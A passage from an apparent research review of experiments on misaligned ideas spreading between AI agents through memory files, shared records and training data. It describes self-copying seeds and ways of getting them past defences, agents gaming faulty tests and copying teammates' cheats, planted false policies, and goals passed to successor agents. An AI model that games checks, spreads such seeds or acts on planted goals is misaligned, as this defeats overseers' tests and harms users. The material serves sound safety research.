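The infection rate is how often a carrier makes a real attempt to pass on the idea, multiplied by how often an attempt succeeds. Agents that had written the idea into SOUL.md made a real attempt about 77% of the time, and about 71% of those attempts succeeded, for an infection rate of about 55%. Agents with the idea in other files made a real attempt about 31% of the time, and about 55% of those attempts succeeded, for a rate of about 17%. Most of the gap comes from how often the agents tried. When agents in the second group woke up, the idea wasn't in their system prompt, and they often overlooked or dismissed the file that contained it.

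The agents chose where to save the idea, which complicates the comparison. An agent with doubts may have been more likely to leave SOUL.md alone, and may also have written a weaker version of the text. To separate the effect of the file from the effect of the wording, an experiment would have to assign identical text at random to one file or the other.

A small study of coding agents, *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026), comes closer to that. In one run, the researchers put four notes relevant to the task into a memory store. The agent had working tools for reading them and instructions that encouraged it to do so, but it never did in 114 turns. In another run, where the software put notes directly into the context, the agent recalled one, deleted one that its own work had made obsolete and wrote a new one. There were only a few runs of each kind, but the results are consistent with those from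 the chain. In five runs that began with an empty store, agents also hardly ever wrote notes unprompted. The agents in the chain may have written more because their partner was asking them to.

### How the idea changes while it keeps spreading

The ideological causes often spread well along the chain while losing their content. The infection rate didn't fall along with the ideology scores. In one chain, an argument for American dominance began with the claim that AI agents depend on American technology. By the late hops, it had become a remark about depending on a certain type of processor and operating system. An appeal for AI rights lost its call for rights but kept a promise that each agent would treat the next one as a real mind.

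Two things wear the content down. Agents are often reluctant to overwrite the default SOUL.md, Haiku especially, so they add the idea to the existing text and it blends with the ordinary helpfulness described there. Agents also put the idea into their own words when they pass it on, and each retelling tends to make it a little more acceptable to the teller. Small losses add up quickly. If each retelling kept a given claim with a probability of 0.9, the claim would survive ten hops only about 35 per cent of the time, since $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$. (The 0.9 is invented.)

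The tendency to spread persists because the experiment selects for it at every hop. In these runs, an agent went on to the next meeting if its files contained something likely to be passed on, whether or not that was the original ideology. A version could therefore lose the politics and still continue, but only if it kept the request to tell others. A high infection rate at the tenth hop shows that the agents kept passing something on, not that all ten had the same objective.

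To find ideas that kept their content as they spread, the researchers reran the search in the chain itself. Drafts now scored well only if they spread over two hops and the infected agents still expressed the ideology when questioned. The search produced texts that instruct each agent to copy them word for word, which removes the main source of loss. Papadopoulos and colleagues compare these texts to a quine, a computer program that prints its own code. Gemini often replaced its whole SOUL.md with such a text. Haiku tended to leave SOUL.md unchanged, so the surviving texts relied on extra files. Even then, many drafts that did well over two hops lost their ideology in longer chains.

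The seeds from the coding team did worse when the researchers moved them to the chain. The AI supremacy and German dominance seeds failed to infect even the first new agent, and the whale seed died out after a few hops. The other three lasted ten hops, but the agents' answers showed little of the ideology, and less as the chain went on. This is reason for caution about the coding-team results, because a text that gets agents to fill their memory files with a cause may still have little effect on agents that receive only files.

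Agents sometimes make errors when copying an idea, and the errors can help it spread. The researchers ran the four action seeds for 20 hops, deleting everything except SOUL.md between sessions so that they could track changes in a single file. All four seeds survived, two of them mostly unchanged and two altered. The researchers then tested each surviving version on 50 new agents, and some of the altered versions spread better than the text they came from. Some of these had softer wording, and others credited the text to a particular agent. The agents made these changes themselves, with no search model revising the text, and the changes that helped the text spread stayed in the chain.

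### Which agents are susceptible

Susceptibility to the action seeds varied widely between models, and more capable models weren't always safer. GPT-5.4 was about as easy to infect as Haiku 4.5, although it had resisted AI supremacy in the coding team. Gemini 3.1 Pro was very resistant, but less so when its SOUL.md was empty. Sonnet 4.6 was immune. Even when the researchers planted the text in its own SOUL.md, it refused to follow the instructions, deleted them and warned the other agent. Since the seeds were developed on Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash, other models might look more resistant than they would be to seeds made for them. The researchers tested this for Sonnet by running the search directly against it, but they found no seed that worked, even with harmless actions, because the model objected to the self-copying itself.

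Susceptibility also depended on an agent's situation. Agents were most susceptible when they had no task and a SOUL.md that said only that their soul was not yet defined. Assigning an agent a personality did not reliably protect it, and one agent playing a pirate adopted a seed and expressed it in pirate slang. Telling agents that the messages came through a social network made them more suspicious and cut the infection rate considerably.

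Giving agents coding tasks also reduced the spread, but mostly by distracting them. When the idea failed to spread, it was usually because an infected agent started up again, found its unfinished project and didn't mention the idea to its partner. The idea was still in its files. One such agent decided to keep the advertising file, then asked its partner about the next coding task. Distraction therefore protects against an outbreak across many agents, but not against a change in the infected agent itself.

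The most effective defence was a short paragraph at the end of SOUL.md. It warned that some ideas are designed to spread between agents and told the agent to refuse any request to both do something and pass the request on. With it, the action seeds stopped spreading. The researchers then ran the search against this defence for 15 generations on Haiku, trying more than 150 texts, and none spread beyond one hop. The warning works well against these seeds because they all have to contain an open request to be passed on. Weckbecker and colleagues' hidden preference for an animal contains no such request, so an agent would have nothing to recognise. Papadopoulos and colleagues say they can't rule out that a more sophisticated text could get past the warning.

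Some of the agents with the warning also persuaded the infected agent to rewrite its SOUL.md, a welcome change that was also lasting and caused by a conversation. One repaired file included advice that the agent should not follow its own instructions blindly and should consult other agents when in doubt. Consulting another agent could be risky if that agent is infected.

Many of the successful seeds, particularly the ideological ones, share a style that mixes talk of consciousness, resonance and surviving memory loss with science-fiction jargon. Much of this style comes from the model that wrote the seeds, since newly generated seeds contain these themes about as often as those that survived selection. Still, removing the themes made the harmful ideologies spread less well on average. The researchers also looked for a direction corresponding to the style in the internal activations of two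 models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-32B. The direction they found was close to personas such as "oracle", and in Qwen it was among the least similar to "assistant". When they strengthened it in a model given a harmless passion, such as a love of books, the model contacted other agents more often. However, the seeds used to find the direction may also have contained stronger appeals to spread the word, which would produce the same result.

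So some infected agents may have been role-playing. An agent that announces its loyalty to a sovereign machine network, in the style of science fiction, could be speaking as a fictional character. Smith and colleagues' check, which is to tell the model that it can stop role-playing, would be easy to run on infected agents.

### Failure on a simulated social network

In the chain, agents wake up with little to do and a partner already connected to them. Papadopoulos and colleagues also tried a less favourable setting, a local copy of Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. On Moltbook itself, they found attempts to spread such ideas but no clear success. Six agents had already filled the copy with posts. A new agent would read a post containing the idea and might save it to its files. The software then wiped the agent's context and moved the site forward by two hours, and the agent had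 to write a post that would infect the next reader.

No seed managed this. Some posts infected the first reader, even with Haiku, but the researchers found none that infected a second, even after trying agents with an empty SOUL.md and a harmless version of the advertising seed. Readers were more suspicious of posts than of direct messages, and other posts competed for their attention. The infected agents' own posts were also much weaker than the original. For example, one agent that had picked up a simple ritual for welcoming newcomers wrote a long philosophical reflection on it, in the style of the surrounding posts, and the instructions got lost.

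The only attempt that partly worked used a script instead of persuasion at the critical step. The researchers changed the installation script in one of the action seeds so that running it overwrote the agent's SOUL.md with the infected text, which meant the agent no longer had to copy the text faithfully. With this change, Gemini 3 Flash agents wrote posts that infected the next agent about 60 per cent of the time. The rate for GPT-5.4 was about 5 per cent, and the seed didn't work on Haiku. An idea spread this way travels largely as ordinary malicious software does, and the natural defence would be to limit which files scripts can write to.

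The two settings differ in so many ways that it's hard to say which difference matters most. I expect working agents to fall somewhere in between, with more to do than the agents in the chain and more direct contact than the readers of a social network.

### Restoring the instructions but keeping the notes

Tallam tested whether restoring an agent's original instruction file, SOUL.md, reverses the effects of the agent's edits if the agent has been collecting notes in the meantime. In the first experiment, the edited self-description favoured quick, decisive advice. The notes came from users who kept asking for speed and fewer caveats, so they repeated the edited instruction in other words. Restoring SOUL.md left these notes in place, and about two-thirds of the shift in the agent's advice remained.

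For the follow-up pilot, Tallam wrote the notes in advance. They were 50 short questions and answers about software, unrelated to the edit. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 each answered ten workplace security questions three times per condition. Tallam measured drift as the difference in meaning between each answer and the original agent's answer to the same question (one minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning).

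| Condition | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Edited instructions | 0.153 | 0.130 |
| Edited instructions and notes | 0.196 | 0.184 |
| Original instructions restored, notes kept | 0.149 | 0.145 |

The drift measured after the instructions were restored (last row) can't be a remnant of the edit, because the notes were the same whatever the instructions said. A restored agent therefore received the same input as an agent with unedited instructions that had been given 50 unrelated questions and answers. The drift probably reflects the style of the notes, at least in part. The notes were full of short answers, and GPT-4o-mini's answers averaged 1,580 characters originally and 575 after the restoration. For Haiku, the irrelevant notes moved the answers further than the edited instructions had.

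The pilot had no condition in which Tallam restored the instructions and also cleared the notes. For a larger study with that condition, Tallam defines a residue ratio:

$$R_{\text{residue}} = \frac{\text{drift after restoring the instructions}}{\text{drift after restoring them and clearing the notes}}$$

A ratio near 1 would mean that the remaining notes make no difference beyond the normal variation between answers. If drift were 0.149 with the notes and 0.02 without them, the ratio would be about 7.5, and the notes would clearly matter. Drift without the notes comes only from sampling noise, so with a fixed random seed it should be zero, which leaves the ratio undefined. Tallam also counts an undefined ratio as a sign that the notes matter, provided that it occurs throughout.

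Even a high ratio wouldn't show that the notes had preserved an objective, since the 50 irrelevant notes would probably produce a high ratio too. The planned study therefore includes a condition with neutral filler of the same length. To count as evidence of a preserved objective, notes that an agent wrote while infected would have to shift its choices towards the idea, and by more than the filler does. So far, the pilot supports only the narrower claim that restoring an instruction file doesn't restore an agent's behaviour if other text stays in its context.

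### Agents that rewrite their own identities

An agent may also rewrite its instructions without anybody urging it to. *MICROVERSE* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) puts 25 agents, all running Claude Haiku 4.5, in a simulated desert where they need water to survive and can talk, trade and fight. Their characters range from a medic who helps the dying to a raider who despises mercy. Each agent has a fixed original profile and a current one that it can edit, both listing its values, goals and moral boundaries. The agents score their new memories for importance from 1 to 10. When an agent's total reaches a threshold, the software shows it both profiles and some of its memories and prompts it to say whether it has changed.

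Over nine runs, the agents added 111 moral boundaries. The largest group, 27 of them, concerned self-deception, as in "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." In a separate test of the threshold, five out of 25 agents revised their profiles at a threshold of 40, two at 80 and one at 150. This decline was expected, because a higher threshold gives agents fewer chances to reflect. Many agents also died of thirst before they could revise their profiles.

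Some agents playing ruthless characters added boundaries that protect others, but Ng and colleagues warn that the agents may not have learned these from their experience in the desert simulation. Developers train these models to be helpful and harmless, and a model playing a raider may simply be drifting back to that default. Showing an agent two versions of itself and asking whether it has changed may also lead it to describe moral growth. Ng and colleagues haven't yet run the same simulation with agents that have no assigned character. If those agents wrote similar boundaries, the raider's would probably reflect the model's default rather than what happened in the simulation.

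The effect was small. In one run, the ruthless characters gained nine boundaries overall, but after the researchers merged near-duplicates and sorted the rest, the net gain in boundaries that protect others was one. That net gain was two at thresholds of 40 and 80, and zero at 150.

The same explanation may apply to the chain, where ideologies became milder as agents retold them. If models tend to rewrite text towards their trained character, some of what agents save after an exchange comes from the model rather than the other agent. An experiment on lasting influence would need a comparison group of agents that reflect and edit their files without meeting other agents. MICROVERSE doesn't have one, and Ng and colleagues haven't yet tested whether changes spread between agents through contact.

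They also measured only the text of the profiles. The simulation doesn't enforce an agent's boundaries, so an agent can write that it will stop making excuses for inaction and then keep waiting. One water trader, Hale, revised his profile five times, eventually describing himself as "capable of self-deception", and never completed a trade.

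## Experiments with shared records and retrieved memories

In the chain of agents, an idea spread because each agent persuaded the next to save it. A shared store can pass on influence without any persuasion. One agent writes something down for its own purposes, and others come across it later, possibly long after the writer's last session.

### How an entry reaches a later agent

Suppose agent A finishes the delivery function and adds a note to its team's store: "Pricing code: match the values in the test file, then submit. Accepted first time." A is only recording what worked. The software encodes the note's meaning as an embedding and adds it to an index. In *MAP-Graph* (2026), a proposal for tracking the origins of shared memories, an entry can also record which agent owns it, who may see it, which sources and earlier entries it derives from, and how far to trust it.

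Weeks later, agent C starts work on a function for import duties. Before calling C's model, the software embeds a description of the task and compares it with the notes in the index. A common measure of the match is

$$s_i = \frac{q \cdot e_i}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert e_i\rVert}$$

where $q$ is the embedding of C's task and $e_i$ is the embedding of note $i$. The score is highest when the two point in the same direction. The software puts the few best matches into C's context, and A's note is among them because delivery charges and import duties are both pricing code.

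This score depends only on what the note is about. *MAP-Graph* points out that such a score can't show which source a note derives from, or whether that source has since been revoked. C sees a line about how this team handles tests, without an unfamiliar sender it might distrust or an argument it might reject. If C follows the note and saves a similar one, the next search will find two notes that agree.

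Agents can use some shared stores without searching them. Sometimes they open a common file that lists their teammates' work, and sometimes the software loads the whole memory at the start of each session. Companies already sell such stores. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, for example, describes memory that several agents can share, each with its own access rights.

C may still want correct code but have concluded that this team accepts matched values. The experiments below therefore need checking for changes in what agents believe they are allowed to do, as well as changes in their objectives.

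### A teammate's cheat in the record

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, put agents in a position much like C's. Vaid ran 17 experiments on six commercial models, with each experiment's design and main outcome fixed in advance. The experiments used 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked. About four in five ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

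Each agent got a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed that test. The instructions forbade writing code for particular test inputs and told the agent to report any task that it couldn't complete as specified. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test. Agents cheated by making the faulty test pass, usually by returning the wrong answer only for that input.

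Seven per cent of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then formed teams of 4 and 16, which worked for three rounds and shared a file of everyone's previous submissions. The software labelled a submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. In the first round the file was empty, yet 33 per cent of agents cheated. The cause was a statement in the team instructions that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When Vaid gave this statement to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. Without it, only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty file cheated, close to the original 7 per cent for agents working alone.

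Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. These groups formed during the experiment, so the agents in the first may have had problems that were easier to cheat on. A later experiment avoided this difficulty by planting a set number of accepted cheats in the file. Planting one instead of none raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 per cent for gpt-5.6-luna, from 9 to 86 per cent for gpt-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for gpt-5.6-terra.

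The cheat could have acted as permission or as a demonstration. Permission seems to matter, because agents copied the same code much more often when the file labelled it as accepted, and they cited the acceptance in their written reasoning. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater cut copying from 96 to 68 per cent. A demonstration would help explain why copying remained common after the reversal, since no honest solution could pass the faulty test and the cheat showed a way that worked. Even an anonymous, unlabelled snippet raised cheating among agents working alone from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60.

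In one variation, Vaid added a note to the file admitting that the visible test was faulty. Cheating fell from 86 to 44 per cent for gpt-4.1 and from 61 to 32 per cent for gpt-5.6-terra, so many of those agents had apparently followed the test because they took it to be what the team wanted. For gpt-5.6-luna, the rate fell only from 95 to 81 per cent. Either luna gives more weight to passing or it treats an acceptance as settling the matter, and the experiment can't show which. But an agent that put passing above everything else would also have cheated when working alone, and luna seldom did.

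Vaid also replaced the automatic labels with an AI reviewer that read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the file, nearly always marked as rejected, 59 (34 per cent) cheated. It is unclear how much the rejected cheat contributed, because this experiment had no comparison group with an empty file, and 33 per cent of agents had cheated with an empty file in the first team experiment. The audit result is better evidence that marking a cheat as rejected doesn't cancel the effect of seeing it.

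Warnings from honest teammates helped, but less so once the cheat had been labelled acceptable. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82 per cent still cheated if the file had already called it accepted.

To test how far cheating could spread, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents submitted honest code, and none of the code was labelled. The share of cheats rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the others. That gap may overstate the neighbours' influence, because a problem that made cheating more likely would increase both the number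 of cheats and the number of agents next to one. Still, cheating spread without anybody approving it. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share of cheats reached only 12 per cent.

Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, never cheated. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

### A new problem and a new agent

The result closest to a lasting change comes from agents that went on to a second problem with an empty file. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70 per cent cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those whose first file had also been empty.

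However, both problems came in a single conversation, so the accepted cheat and the agent's own first answer were still in its context. The cheating had carried over to a new task, which is one sign of an objective, but this didn't test whether it would survive a cleared context. Vaid tested that separately by having the first agent write notes and giving a fresh agent only those notes and the second problem. The rates were then 39 and 32 per cent. With 168 agents in each group, a gap at least that large would occur nearly one time in five if the notes had no effect.

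So the conversation probably caused most of the apparent change in the agent. The network results support this, since all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem. The notes may have had so little effect because nothing prompted the first agent to write down a general policy on faulty tests. In the mind-virus experiments, by contrast, a partner urged the agent to save the idea.

Vaid didn't test what happens when the agents change but the shared file stays. The paper leaves open whether an accepted cheat that enters a shared memory can produce lasting misalignment.

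### Cheats that outlive the first cheater

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, come closer to that test. They trained small open-weight models until the models learned to fool the software that runs the tests, then showed the models' code to agents without that training. A submission counted as a cheat only if it contained one of three known tricks, passed the ordinary tests and failed a stricter checker that the tricks couldn't fool.

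In one version, a cheating agent and an ordinary one each solved the same task, then recorded their code and results in a shared memory that the ordinary agent could consult in later rounds. Qwen3-235B and Claude Opus 4.7 adopted the cheating agent's tricks most often. Because the stored code was for earlier tasks, these agents were reusing a strategy rather than copying an answer.

In another version, each agent saw $k$ passing submissions from the agent before it, so only the first saw the original cheater's code. Across all the tasks, cheating tended to become less common along the chain, because honest solutions also passed and took some of the $k$ places. On hard tasks, where honest solutions were scarce, cheating persisted in several chains, and it grew in one set of chains made up of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents. Code comments also justified the cheating more often and more persuasively as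 the chain went on. In the Taiwanese recall study, too, most of the influence came from reasons.

Hu and colleagues work out when cheating should grow. Let $x_t$ be the share of cheats among the passing submissions at step $t$. If $x_t$ is small, an agent that sees $k$ of them has a chance of about $k x_t$ of seeing exactly one cheat. Let $\theta_1$ be the probability that it then cheats, and $u_0$ the probability that an agent with only honest examples solves the task. Then

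$$x_{t+1} \approx \mathcal{R}\,x_t, \qquad \mathcal{R} = \frac{k\,\theta_1}{u_0}$$

and cheating grows if $\mathcal{R}$ is above 1. To take invented numbers, suppose an agent sees five examples and follows a single cheat one time in ten. If it can solve 80 per cent of tasks honestly, $\mathcal{R}$ is 0.625 and the cheats die out. If it can solve only 25 per cent, $\mathcal{R}$ is 2 and they double at each step, at least while they are rare. The agent is equally willing to copy in both cases.

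The derivation assumes that agents cheat only when their examples include a cheat. This roughly matches a related experiment, in which coding agents following plans from an ordinary agent produced almost no cheats. If the assumption holds, the growth happens in the pool of examples, and none of the agents needs a new objective. Removing every cheat from the pool would stop the growth, but removing only the original cheater's code would not, since by then the pool contains other agents' versions.

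The models rank differently in this study than in Vaid's. Claude Opus 4.7 copied one of the tricks in 52 to 85 per cent of submissions, depending on the number of examples, while GPT-5.5 did so in fewer than 1 per cent. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different versions of both companies' models, but they are a reason not to call any company's models resistant. GPT-5.5's low rate also depended on the set-up. When its first attempt failed and it could see the error messages and try again, it then used that trick in roughly 15 to 25 per cent of cases.

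### Memories of an agent's own work

Retrieved memories can change behaviour even if no other agent had a hand in them. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through a set of ordinary software problems three times, summarising its strategies as it went. They then asked it to write harmful code. Without the summaries it refused 99.4 per cent of requests, and with them in its context 54.4 per cent, a drop of 45 percentage points. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. All the memories came from the agent's own tasks, so this isn't evidence of influence between agents. It does show that entries with nothing harmful in them can have a harmful effect, and a shared store would deliver the same entries to everyone. (The study also covers self-training, which changes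 the weights.)

Advice on fixing software doesn't obviously give an agent a reason to help with malware, so the extra text may have just distracted it from its safety training, as Tallam's irrelevant notes shifted an agent's answers. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026). They let agents build up memories from harmless tasks and retrieve the three most relevant at each step. In a comparison run, they removed the memories and lengthened the instructions by the same amount. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that web-browsing agents carried out.

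| Model | No memories | With memories | Longer instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The content of the memories was therefore responsible, and removing them returned the rates almost to their original level. Zhao and colleagues think the memories make agents more inclined to act, because they are all records of how to get something done. Retrieving more of them made the agents less safe. Adding records of refusals made the agents safer, but also led them to refuse harmless requests. Since the effect depended on which examples the agents read, the memories seem to have changed how readily the agents act, rather than given them a goal of causing harm.

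A second experiment by Shao and colleagues looks more like a change of aim. They simulated a customer service agent over 100 rounds, storing its actions and the ratings it received. Its behaviour stayed stable until about round 60, then became much less safe. Shortly before, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and from then on it treated refunds as a way to get high ratings. In a related test with 40 hand-written histories, leading models often did what had scored well in the past against the interests of the customer or the company, but none did so without the histories.

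The agent may have started to care about ratings, or it may have inferred from its files that the company wants high ratings. Telling agents that their memories were for reference only and that they had to decide for themselves reduced unsafe responses in these tests from 71.8 to 51.4 per cent. So some of the agents had been treating past successes as rules. The instruction didn't help in the other cases, but this doesn't prove that those agents had a new objective, because the examples were still in the context and the models could have kept imitating them.

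Both studies compare an agent with memories and the same agent without them. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied how the risk changes as memory builds up. They saved copies of the memory at several points and gave the agent the same requests with each copy. Simply counting failures over time would have been misleading. When they ran an email agent on a mailbox from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, failures accumulated even without memory because the emails became more sensitive. They counted a failure only if the agent without memory handled the request safely and the unsafe content could have come from the memory.

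Failures became more common as harmless entries accumulated, both in office assistants with various memory designs and in agents like OpenClaw. Changing the order of the entries made little difference. Many of the failures were plain mistakes, such as answering one diabetic patient with details from another's records. In such cases the agent has more material to misuse, but its objective hasn't changed.

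SEABENCH, whose paired design appeared earlier, adds newer models and lets agents decide what to save. Das and colleagues gave personal assistants everyday jobs, with feedback that rewarded speed and completeness, then froze whatever the assistants had saved and tested them on new jobs. The assistants failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while the paired assistants that had saved nothing failed none. The zero is partly due to the method, because the researchers searched for tests that the assistants with nothing saved would pass. Across all 3,435 tests tried during that search, the assistants with saved material failed 1,105 (32 per cent) and those without it failed 833 (24 per cent). This comparison is fairer, though the tests still came from that search and aren't typical of everyday use.

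Assistants that could change only their memory failed 37 per cent of the selected tests, and those that could change only their tools failed 56 per cent. One assistant rewrote a tool that had hidden sensitive details by default so that it hid them only on request. Memory failures often began with a note that had lost its context, which led the assistant to apply a rule from one job to every job. Reasoning traces were also available for one model, Kimi K2.5, which overrode a safety limit in 39 per cent of them after saving updates, against 21 per cent without updates. Those assistants had sometimes noticed the limit and gone past it, which is harder to explain by missing information, though they may still have believed that an earlier job had given them permission.

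### False policies and inherited goals

The entries in the studies described so far were by-products of work, but someone can also write an entry to steer the agents that read it. In *The Misattribution Gap*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) added documents that looked like company compliance policies to a store shared by three agents. In the main setting, the agents prepared financial reports, and the documents led them to include customer identifiers that the company's real rules prohibited. In 59 of 65 valid cases, an agent cited the document as an authority in its reasoning and then complied. The researchers' safety measure fell to about a fifth of its starting level within the first five of 20 simulated sessions and stayed there.

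An outside attacker wrote the text here, but it reached the agents by the same route A's note would take. This is also the clearest case of agents whose objective hadn't changed, because they were still trying to follow company policy but had the wrong policy.

An observer could easily mistake harm caused by a stored document for a fault in the model. Ahad and colleagues applied an automated method for tracing failures to 64 cases where a stored document had caused the harm, and the method identified the model as the cause every time. They also proved that any log produced by an agent with a false entry in its memory could equally have come from a misaligned agent with a clean memory. A company that reads only the logs might therefore retrain the model and leave the document in place. The proof doesn't apply to tests that change the memory and compare the results, and one such test found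 the responsible entry in 87.5 per cent of cases with no false alarms.

*Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay et al., 2026) studied memory entries that an agent writes on purpose for a successor. The first agent's system prompt gave it an unwanted goal that it couldn't carry out in its own session, for example because it lacked a tool. The second agent had a normal prompt and an unrelated task, but the software loaded the first agent's memory into the second agent's context. In one scenario, the goal was to soften emails that the user had dictated and wanted sent word for word.

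Across ten models, the first agent saved the goal and the second acted on it in 58 per cent of runs. The figure was 18 per cent when the first agent's prompt described only its values, without naming a goal, and zero when the prompt was normal. The researchers used an automated search to find effective prompts, so the two higher figures show that this can happen but don't indicate how likely it is.

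This meets the definition of a lasting change, since the second agent's session contained nothing from the first except what the first agent had saved. The change also persisted in some cases when the researchers inserted up to 100 unrelated sessions between the two agents. In eight of the model and scenario pairs, those sessions added many new notes. In five of the eight, the later agent acted on the goal nearly as often as before. In the other three, the effect faded. Intervening agents had flagged the note as hostile or suspect in two of these, and in the third it seems to have been overlooked among the other notes. The intervening agents could add notes but not delete any, so one that distrusted the goal could only write a warning.

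It is less clear that the second agents took on the goal as their own. They attempted the action in 72 per cent of runs when they had a suitable opportunity, but also in 32 per cent of runs when they didn't, which looks more like following an instruction than waiting for a chance. The wording of the notes is another reason for doubt. An AI auditor that screened each note before it entered the memory cut success from 48 to 14 per cent for plainly harmful goals, but only from 68 to 40 per cent for milder ones. Notes about milder goals can pass for ordinary policies or lessons learned, and if the auditor took them at face value, the second agents may have too.

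### Deleting the entry

In all these experiments, the agents that read the stored entries kept the same weights, so if Tallam's argument is right, removing an entry and everything derived from it would undo its effect in a new session. Zhao and colleagues' results fit this, although they removed all the retrieved memories at once. Das and colleagues note that identifying one saved item as the cause would require a comparison with an agent that differs only in that item, which SEABENCH doesn't include. Vaid lists removing a rejected cheat from the shared file as something still to test.

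Finding everything derived from an entry is harder than deleting the entry, because agents copy it, reword it and act on it. When Das, Tay and colleagues removed the memory tools but let ordinary files persist, the first agents wrote their goal into a file in 74 per cent of sessions, and the second agents found it and acted on it in 11 per cent of runs. Software makes derived copies as well. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes a scheduled process called dreaming, which goes through past sessions and memory stores, extracts patterns such as workflows that several agents have settled on, and updates the memory, with or without a person reviewing the changes. If A and C had both saved notes about matching test values, dreaming could turn them into a general rule that remains after somebody deletes both notes.

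Some products make part of this easier. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, every change to a memory creates a permanent saved version, so an operator can restore the text from before a certain date. Doing so doesn't undo changes to the code or private files that agents wrote in the meantime. Tencent's Team Memory, released as a test version in August 2026, also tracks who owns each item and which version is valid. Kerner (2026), in *Tencent's Team Memory shares AI agent memory across a team*, found nothing in the product's documentation about correcting a fact that other agents have already read and reused.

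## Experiments on training models from other models' outputs and from interaction logs

Once a developer has trained a model on an exchange between agents, deleting the notes it left no longer undoes its effect. Whether an exchange ends up in training data depends on what companies log, keep and reward.

### From a conversation to the weights

Whether B's message would reach the training data depends on several decisions that B doesn't make. The company that runs the agents decides what to log, and its agreement with the model's developer determines whether the developer may train on the logs. In the delivery-charges case, a full log would contain B's message, A's reasoning, the gamed function and the test result.

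The developer then filters the logs, mostly with software that removes duplicates, personal details and harmful content. A short function that passes its test would probably get through. A stricter filter might flag B's message as manipulation and remove it, but that could make things worse if A's code stays in, because training would then teach a model to game tests unprompted rather than when a teammate argues for it.

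Next, the developer chooses which examples to train on. An obvious choice is the attempts that succeeded, which would include A's function. The developer then tests the new model and decides whether to release it. Those tests could catch the problem only if they include tasks where code can pass without being correct.

### Imitation and reward

A developer can train a model to imitate logged text or reward it for doing well. In simplified form, both methods change the weights by

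$$\Delta w \propto \sum_i r_i\,\nabla_w \log \pi_w(a_i \mid m_i, c_i)$$

where $a_i$ is an output, $m_i$ and $c_i$ are the saved state and context it came from, and $r_i$ is how strongly to reinforce it. In imitation, also called supervised fine-tuning, $r_i$ is 1 for every logged output that the developer kept. In reward training, the model makes fresh attempts and a grader sets $r_i$ for each one. The grader can be a person, a test suite or another model, and $r_i$ can be negative.

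Suppose an agent finishes its work by writing "Later versions should care about passing tests above all." If the developer keeps the log and trains a new model to imitate it, that model becomes more likely to write the sentence, and perhaps to act on it. Reward training reinforces the sentence only if the grader liked the attempt that contained it, and would reinforce an irrelevant sentence in the same attempt just as much. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* makes this point about training on human feedback, where people decide what to reinforce, so an AI has no intended way to pass knowledge to its successors. To create one, it would already have to be gaming its own training, perhaps with other copies of itself, and even then it might not be able to pass on anything specific. But the paper adds that developers who want their models to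 remember past work might also use supervised training on that work, which would provide a way.

The grader is the weak point of reward training. If the grader is the test file with three addresses, the gamed function earns full reward whether or not B wrote to A.

A grader can also pass on its own traits. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, using a teacher model that they had deliberately misaligned. Some student models imitated the teacher's answers to harmless prompts. Others wrote their own answers, and the teacher supplied only the probability it would have given each token. The second group inherited more of the misalignment, even though it never trained on the teacher's text. This kind of grading gives the student a signal for every token, though, which carries far more information about the grader than a single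 pass or fail for a whole task.

### A preference hidden in numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a model can pick up a trait from text that seems unrelated to it. They told a teacher model in its system prompt that it loved owls, then had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers, and fine-tuned a student, which started as the same model as the teacher, on the rest without the system prompt. GPT-4.1 nano named the owl as its favourite animal in 12 per cent of answers before this training and in more than 60 per cent afterwards. Misaligned teachers passed on misalignment in the same way, through numbers, code and written reasoning. The owl preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to Qwen, a different company's model.

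The teacher's preference for owls was temporary because it came from a system prompt and would have vanished with it. Training the student on what the teacher wrote under that prompt gave the student a lasting preference for owls. If B's arguments put A into a particular state for an afternoon, training on A's output from that afternoon could in principle have the same effect, even if a filter removed every mention of the arguments. However, all the student's training examples came from a teacher with the same preference, whereas a real set of logs would mix A's output from that afternoon with thousands of sessions that B did not influence.

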